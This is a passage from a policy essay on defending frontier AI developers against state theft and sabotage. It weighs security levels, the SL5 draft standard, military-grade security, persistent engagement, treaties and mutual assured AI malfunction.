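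Google DeepMind has recommended security between levels 2 and 4 for its own models, depending on what they can do. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies' safety plans, the company reserves level 4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The blog criticises the recommendations because they give no details and do not bind the company.

One incident in 2026 suggests that Anthropic could miss less sophisticated intruders too. A few contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any model weights,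 and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned about it from an outside tip, and monitoring that weak undermines threats of punishment as well as defence.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that by July 2025 OpenAI had begun keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to connect, and limiting employees to projects they were cleared for. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic told reporters in December 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on the computers it uses for development.

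### What level 5 would cost

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible, and that developing the necessary measures might take around five years and would probably require help from national security agencies. That estimate still looks reasonable for a whole company. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, is trying to make level 5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its first draft standard.

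*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard designed to withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would train and study their models on a network with no outside connections, and keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves inside it, each of which would have to fit in one building. Staff would use encrypted disks to carry out any data that exceeded an enclave's limited connection. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

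Companies cannot add some of these defences later. Secure buildings take years to construct, and chip designers need to know years ahead which protections to build in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes the same point about data centres, and warns that those now planned are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The US government has started work on common standards. In August 2026 its standards institute, NIST, published a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

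Companies may be unable to solve two problems on their own. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has corrupted.

Progress has been faster on the narrower task of securing data centres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a level 5 centre of this kind can already be built. Data would pass through devices that physically allow only one-way flow. The software would be fixed and outside connections limited, so RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency work, not for a public chatbot. The weights would still be exposed during training unless the developer protected that stage too.

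There appears to be no public estimate of what level 5 would cost a leading developer. Delays may matter more to the companies than the expense, because they are competing to release better models. Lohn estimates that Chinese models trail by about half a year, so a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of that lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, then by this rough measure the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points or so. But reaching level 5 will take more than a single six-week delay, and an isolated network could slow down every later model.

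A company may build the model most worth stealing before it has level 5 defences. The draft standard is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, since a rival that stole its model could use it to build better ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, companies will probably reach that point before they reach level 5.

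### Should AI companies have military-grade security?

Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the United States treats AI developers as ordinary technology companies when they are closer to private nuclear facilities. He regards prosecutions such as Linwei Ding's as reactive, because they catch spies after the secrets have been taken. He would divide models into three groups. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them, disclose the results and keep the weights secret. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, a new system of classified information and security clearances for staff.

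Arnold draws much of his evidence from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. This is good evidence that basic weaknesses remain, but military methods may not remove them. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Requiring security clearances would also exclude many of the foreign researchers American developers depend on, and Lohn wants the United States to attract more of them.

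Lohn would start with legal duties instead. AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and they earn money by giving huge numbers of people access to their models. He suggests binding security rules for developers large enough to afford them, and notes that California already uses annual revenue of $500 million as one test of size. Congress could also refuse to help AI companies with energy, finance or permits until they show they can protect their technology. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

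Siebens and Pytlak agree that defence is essential but, like Glaser, doubt that it deters hackers who lose little by failing. They add that a failed attempt teaches the hacker about the target, which may make the next attempt more likely to succeed. RAND's study supports their view that failure loses hackers little, because states build hacking tools once and reuse them against many victims.

How much layered security helps depends heavily on how many times an attacker tries. The table assumes that the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of getting past each layer and that neither side learns from earlier attempts.

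| Independent layers | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as at level 3 | 49% | Almost 100% |
| 4, as at level 4 | 24% | Almost 100% |
| 8, as at level 5 | 6% | 70% |

Even eight layers probably fail against an opponent who can freely try 20 times. AI is likely to make this worse because, as Lohn warned, an AI agent can keep probing for places where the holes in several layers line up. However, strong defences also reduce the number of attempts. If they force a state to use top-priority operations, and it can spare only three a year, its chance of success falls to about 16 per cent.

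Siebens and Pytlak's argument is therefore strongest for phishing and weakest for the theft of a well-guarded model. Even if they are right, much of Arnold's case still holds, because he wants to stop thefts whether or not anyone is deterred.

### Disrupting hackers before they strike

Persistent engagement is the doctrine of continuously disrupting opponents' cyber operations instead of relying on threats. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, argued for it in the journal *Orbis* in 2017, and US Cyber Command adopted it the following year.

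Critics of cyber deterrence have argued that deterrence suits nuclear weapons because its goal is that no one uses them. States can go for decades without doing so, and any use would be unmistakable. Computer networks, however, constantly connect every state to its opponents, so each can always reach the others and always has some reason to. Most operations are also too small to justify serious retaliation, but together they can shift the balance of power. A government that waits for an attack before considering a penalty will still be responding to one theft when another is under way.

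Fischerkeller and Harknett thought deterrence could still prevent cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack, which might include one that burned down a data centre. Below that level, they expected rivals to settle into what they called agreed competition. Siebens and Pytlak quote their view that states may tacitly agree to "compete robustly short of armed conflict". This agreement develops as each side learns from repeated contact what the other will tolerate.

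To protect an AI developer, Cyber Command might break into the network of a contractor like QTFY and find that it was preparing to attack the developer. Cyber Command could then warn the developer, wipe the contractor's servers and publish the contractor's malware so that other potential victims could block it. American teams also search allied governments' networks for intruders when invited, and could do the same for a chip supplier if its government agreed. Japan and South Korea, which both have important chip industries, have recently announced more active approaches to cyber defence.

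There is little public evidence that counter-operations work. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. Two years later it disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network of infected computers that officials feared would interfere with the presidential election. Both operations inconvenienced their targets at an important moment. But TrickBot's operators soon began to rebuild, just as a botnet related to the KV botnet grew after the FBI took KV down.

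The best figures on how long disruption lasts come from 2013, when Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit and the unit's activity stayed below normal for almost 160 days. If that was typical, the United States would have to disrupt each group at least twice a year to keep its activity below normal. But one unit's reaction to one report is a weak basis for a forecast, and hackers who can use AI to write new tools may recover faster.

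The larger record is not encouraging either. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both operated for years after Cyber Command adopted the doctrine. Its supporters can reply that there would have been more such campaigns without it, but nobody outside government can check, because most of the operations are secret. Deterrence is hard to assess for the same reason.

Persistent engagement is also better suited to long hacking campaigns, which use infrastructure that Cyber Command can find and damage, than to theft by insiders. It would not have stopped Ding, who copied his employer's files. Because a thief needs to steal a model only once, an operation that delays the theft by five months helps only if the company uses the time to improve its security or make the model obsolete.

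The doctrine can also alarm opponents, because preparing an attack looks much like spying. A Chinese AI laboratory that found American hackers in its systems could not be sure they were only looking for plans to steal from an American laboratory. Siebens and Pytlak think agreed competition has already become too damaging for the victims to accept as normal.

### Could states agree to leave AI projects alone?

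A treaty on this could build on existing agreements. In 2013 a group of governments at the United Nations agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 governments added norms. One is that states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, and another is that they should protect the integrity of supply chains. A government that regards data centres as critical infrastructure could already claim that the norms protect them. But the norms are not legally binding, and Siebens and Pytlak attribute their weak effect to poor enforcement.

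India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a more specific model. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, and the agreement has survived several military crises. It helps that both countries have such sites, and that an attack would be noticed by everyone and could spread radiation across the border.

An agreement on AI would have only some of these advantages. The United States and China both depend on large data centres that they cannot hide, so each would gain from a mutual promise not to damage them. American developers have more to lose from the theft of weights, so China would want something in return for promising not to steal them, probably better access to chips.

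Verification also depends on the act.

| Promise | How a breach would appear | Could anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to damage data centres | Fire, power failure or broken equipment | Often, if investigators can rule out an accident |
| Not to corrupt training | A model that performs worse than expected | Rarely |
| Not to steal weights | A large transfer of data, or nothing at all | Only if the developer detects the transfer |
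| Not to blackmail or recruit staff | An employee who reports an approach | Only if someone talks |

The most practical agreement would be a peacetime promise not to physically damage data centres or the power systems that serve them. Neither side is likely to extend it to wartime, because armed forces increasingly run AI on commercial computers. The promise would not stop theft or spying, which have so far been the more common threats to AI developers.

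Governments sometimes make promises that nobody can check. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required neither country to give up anything it was known to want. A promise not to steal AI would require China to give up more, and experience with the 2015 pledge gives American officials reason to be cautious. In Lohn's view, China now seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology.

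The AI talks that China's commerce ministry mentioned in September 2026 would be an obvious place to discuss attacks on AI projects, but it is unclear whether either side wants to.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a kind of restraint that requires no agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

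Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a government that sees a rival close to building a very powerful AI system. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dominate every other state. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it will try to disable the project before the rival succeeds. They argue that no state will make an open bid for dominance knowing this, and they believe that this standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, already describes the position of the leading powers.

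The claim depends on sabotage being much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, spies could recruit its staff or hack its computers. A government could also threaten something unrelated to AI.

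Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state might start by spying on a developer's messages and phones, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. They put the theft of model weights on the same rung as this sabotage. After that, the state might openly disable a data centre by hacking its cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally widen the conflict.

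Mutual malfunction is meant to restrain states from racing towards superintelligence by making them fear that rivals will sabotage their projects. An American promise to punish sabotage would weaken this restraint, because the United States could race with less fear of interference. If Washington accepted mutual malfunction instead, it would have to treat some Chinese attacks on American developers as a legitimate response to a dangerous project, and could hardly impose sanctions for them.

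Strong defences create a similar conflict. A developer at level 5 would be much harder to hack, but its data centre would still be vulnerable to missiles. A rival determined to stop the developer would have lost its quieter options and might turn to violence sooner. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want companies to keep weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. Taken together, their advice implies security that stops criminals but lets a great power interfere. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly close to that level now.

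One possible compromise is to punish sabotage of ordinary AI work but not of projects that exceed some limit. The United States and China would have to agree on the limit and on a way to check compliance. Otherwise any saboteur could claim that its target was about to exceed the limit.

### Would states know when to strike?

Critics have attacked the idea on several grounds. The first is that it lacks a clear trigger, because progress towards superintelligence is gradual, unlike a nuclear launch. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully automated AI research as the main danger sign, because thousands of AIs doing research around the clock might make ten years of progress in one. The draft level 5 standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. But companies are automating research by degrees, so a government could not easily tell when one had gone too far.

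Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states should set out the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. A rival could learn from their ladder what might happen to it, but much less about which of its actions would provoke that response.

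A rival's progress in AI is also hard to see. Satellites can find a data centre, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. A state that misses a breakthrough will act too late, and one that overestimates its rival may attack a harmless project. Jason Ross Arnold, who wants military-grade security for the riskiest models, has also raised this objection. The paper answers that a state can spy on most AI companies with one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service that many of them use. It also suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was obeying the rules. But spying becomes harder as companies improve their security, and the paper itself calls the inspection idea speculative.

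Secrecy can also prevent deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may blame a poor result on bad luck. In that case the attack may delay the project but cannot deter anyone, because the victim will try again and other states will learn nothing from its failure.

The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A government that thinks its rival is weeks away from a decisive lead has little time to check its information, and the rival has a reason to hurry or to strike first. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks, so that states can disable a project without killing people. Hendrycks has since replied to critics that this kind of deterrence is still the best option available. The paper rejects a voluntary halt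 because no state could trust the others to observe it, and an attempt at monopoly because rivals would attack it. Mutual malfunction might still fail, even if the paper is right about both alternatives.

History gives the prediction only limited support. As the paper notes, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Stuxnet shows that states sometimes sabotage a rival's most important projects, but it only delayed Iran's enrichment. As of early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. American developers are also openly trying to automate AI research, which they would probably be more reluctant to do if they expected another state to stop them.

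### Combining them with a threat of punishment

Of the three alternatives, better defences add most to a threat of punishment. They reduce what an attacker can expect to gain, and the monitoring that stops some intruders also provides evidence for punishing others. The threat makes repeated attempts riskier, which helps with the main weakness of layered security. Defence is also the only alternative with recent evidence of success at AI companies, where safeguards slowed distillation in 2026 without any punishment. Defence and threats conflict mainly if companies treat a threat as a reason to spend less on defence.

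Persistent engagement can support or undermine threats of punishment, depending on how a government uses it. Government hackers who watch an opponent's network may discover who ordered a theft, but their agency may refuse to let prosecutors use the evidence if that would reveal its access. Constant disruption also weakens deterrence, which works because a state can avoid punishment by holding back. A contractor whose servers Cyber Command will attack in any case has nothing to gain from leaving AI developers alone. The government could preserve the incentive to hold back by saving its most damaging operations for groups that cross a stated line.

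An agreement not to damage data centres would support a threat of punishment, because both sides would have accepted the rule before anyone broke it. The threat of sanctions also helped to produce the 2015 pledge. Sanctions and agreements conflict in their timing, because new sanctions can end talks that might lead to an agreement.

Mutual malfunction conflicts with a promise to punish sabotage, and its proposed escalation ladder also includes the theft of weights as a move that rivals should expect. A government could still punish theft by companies and criminals while accepting that other great powers might disable its most dangerous projects. But it would have to tell its own AI developers that it would not try to deter those attacks.
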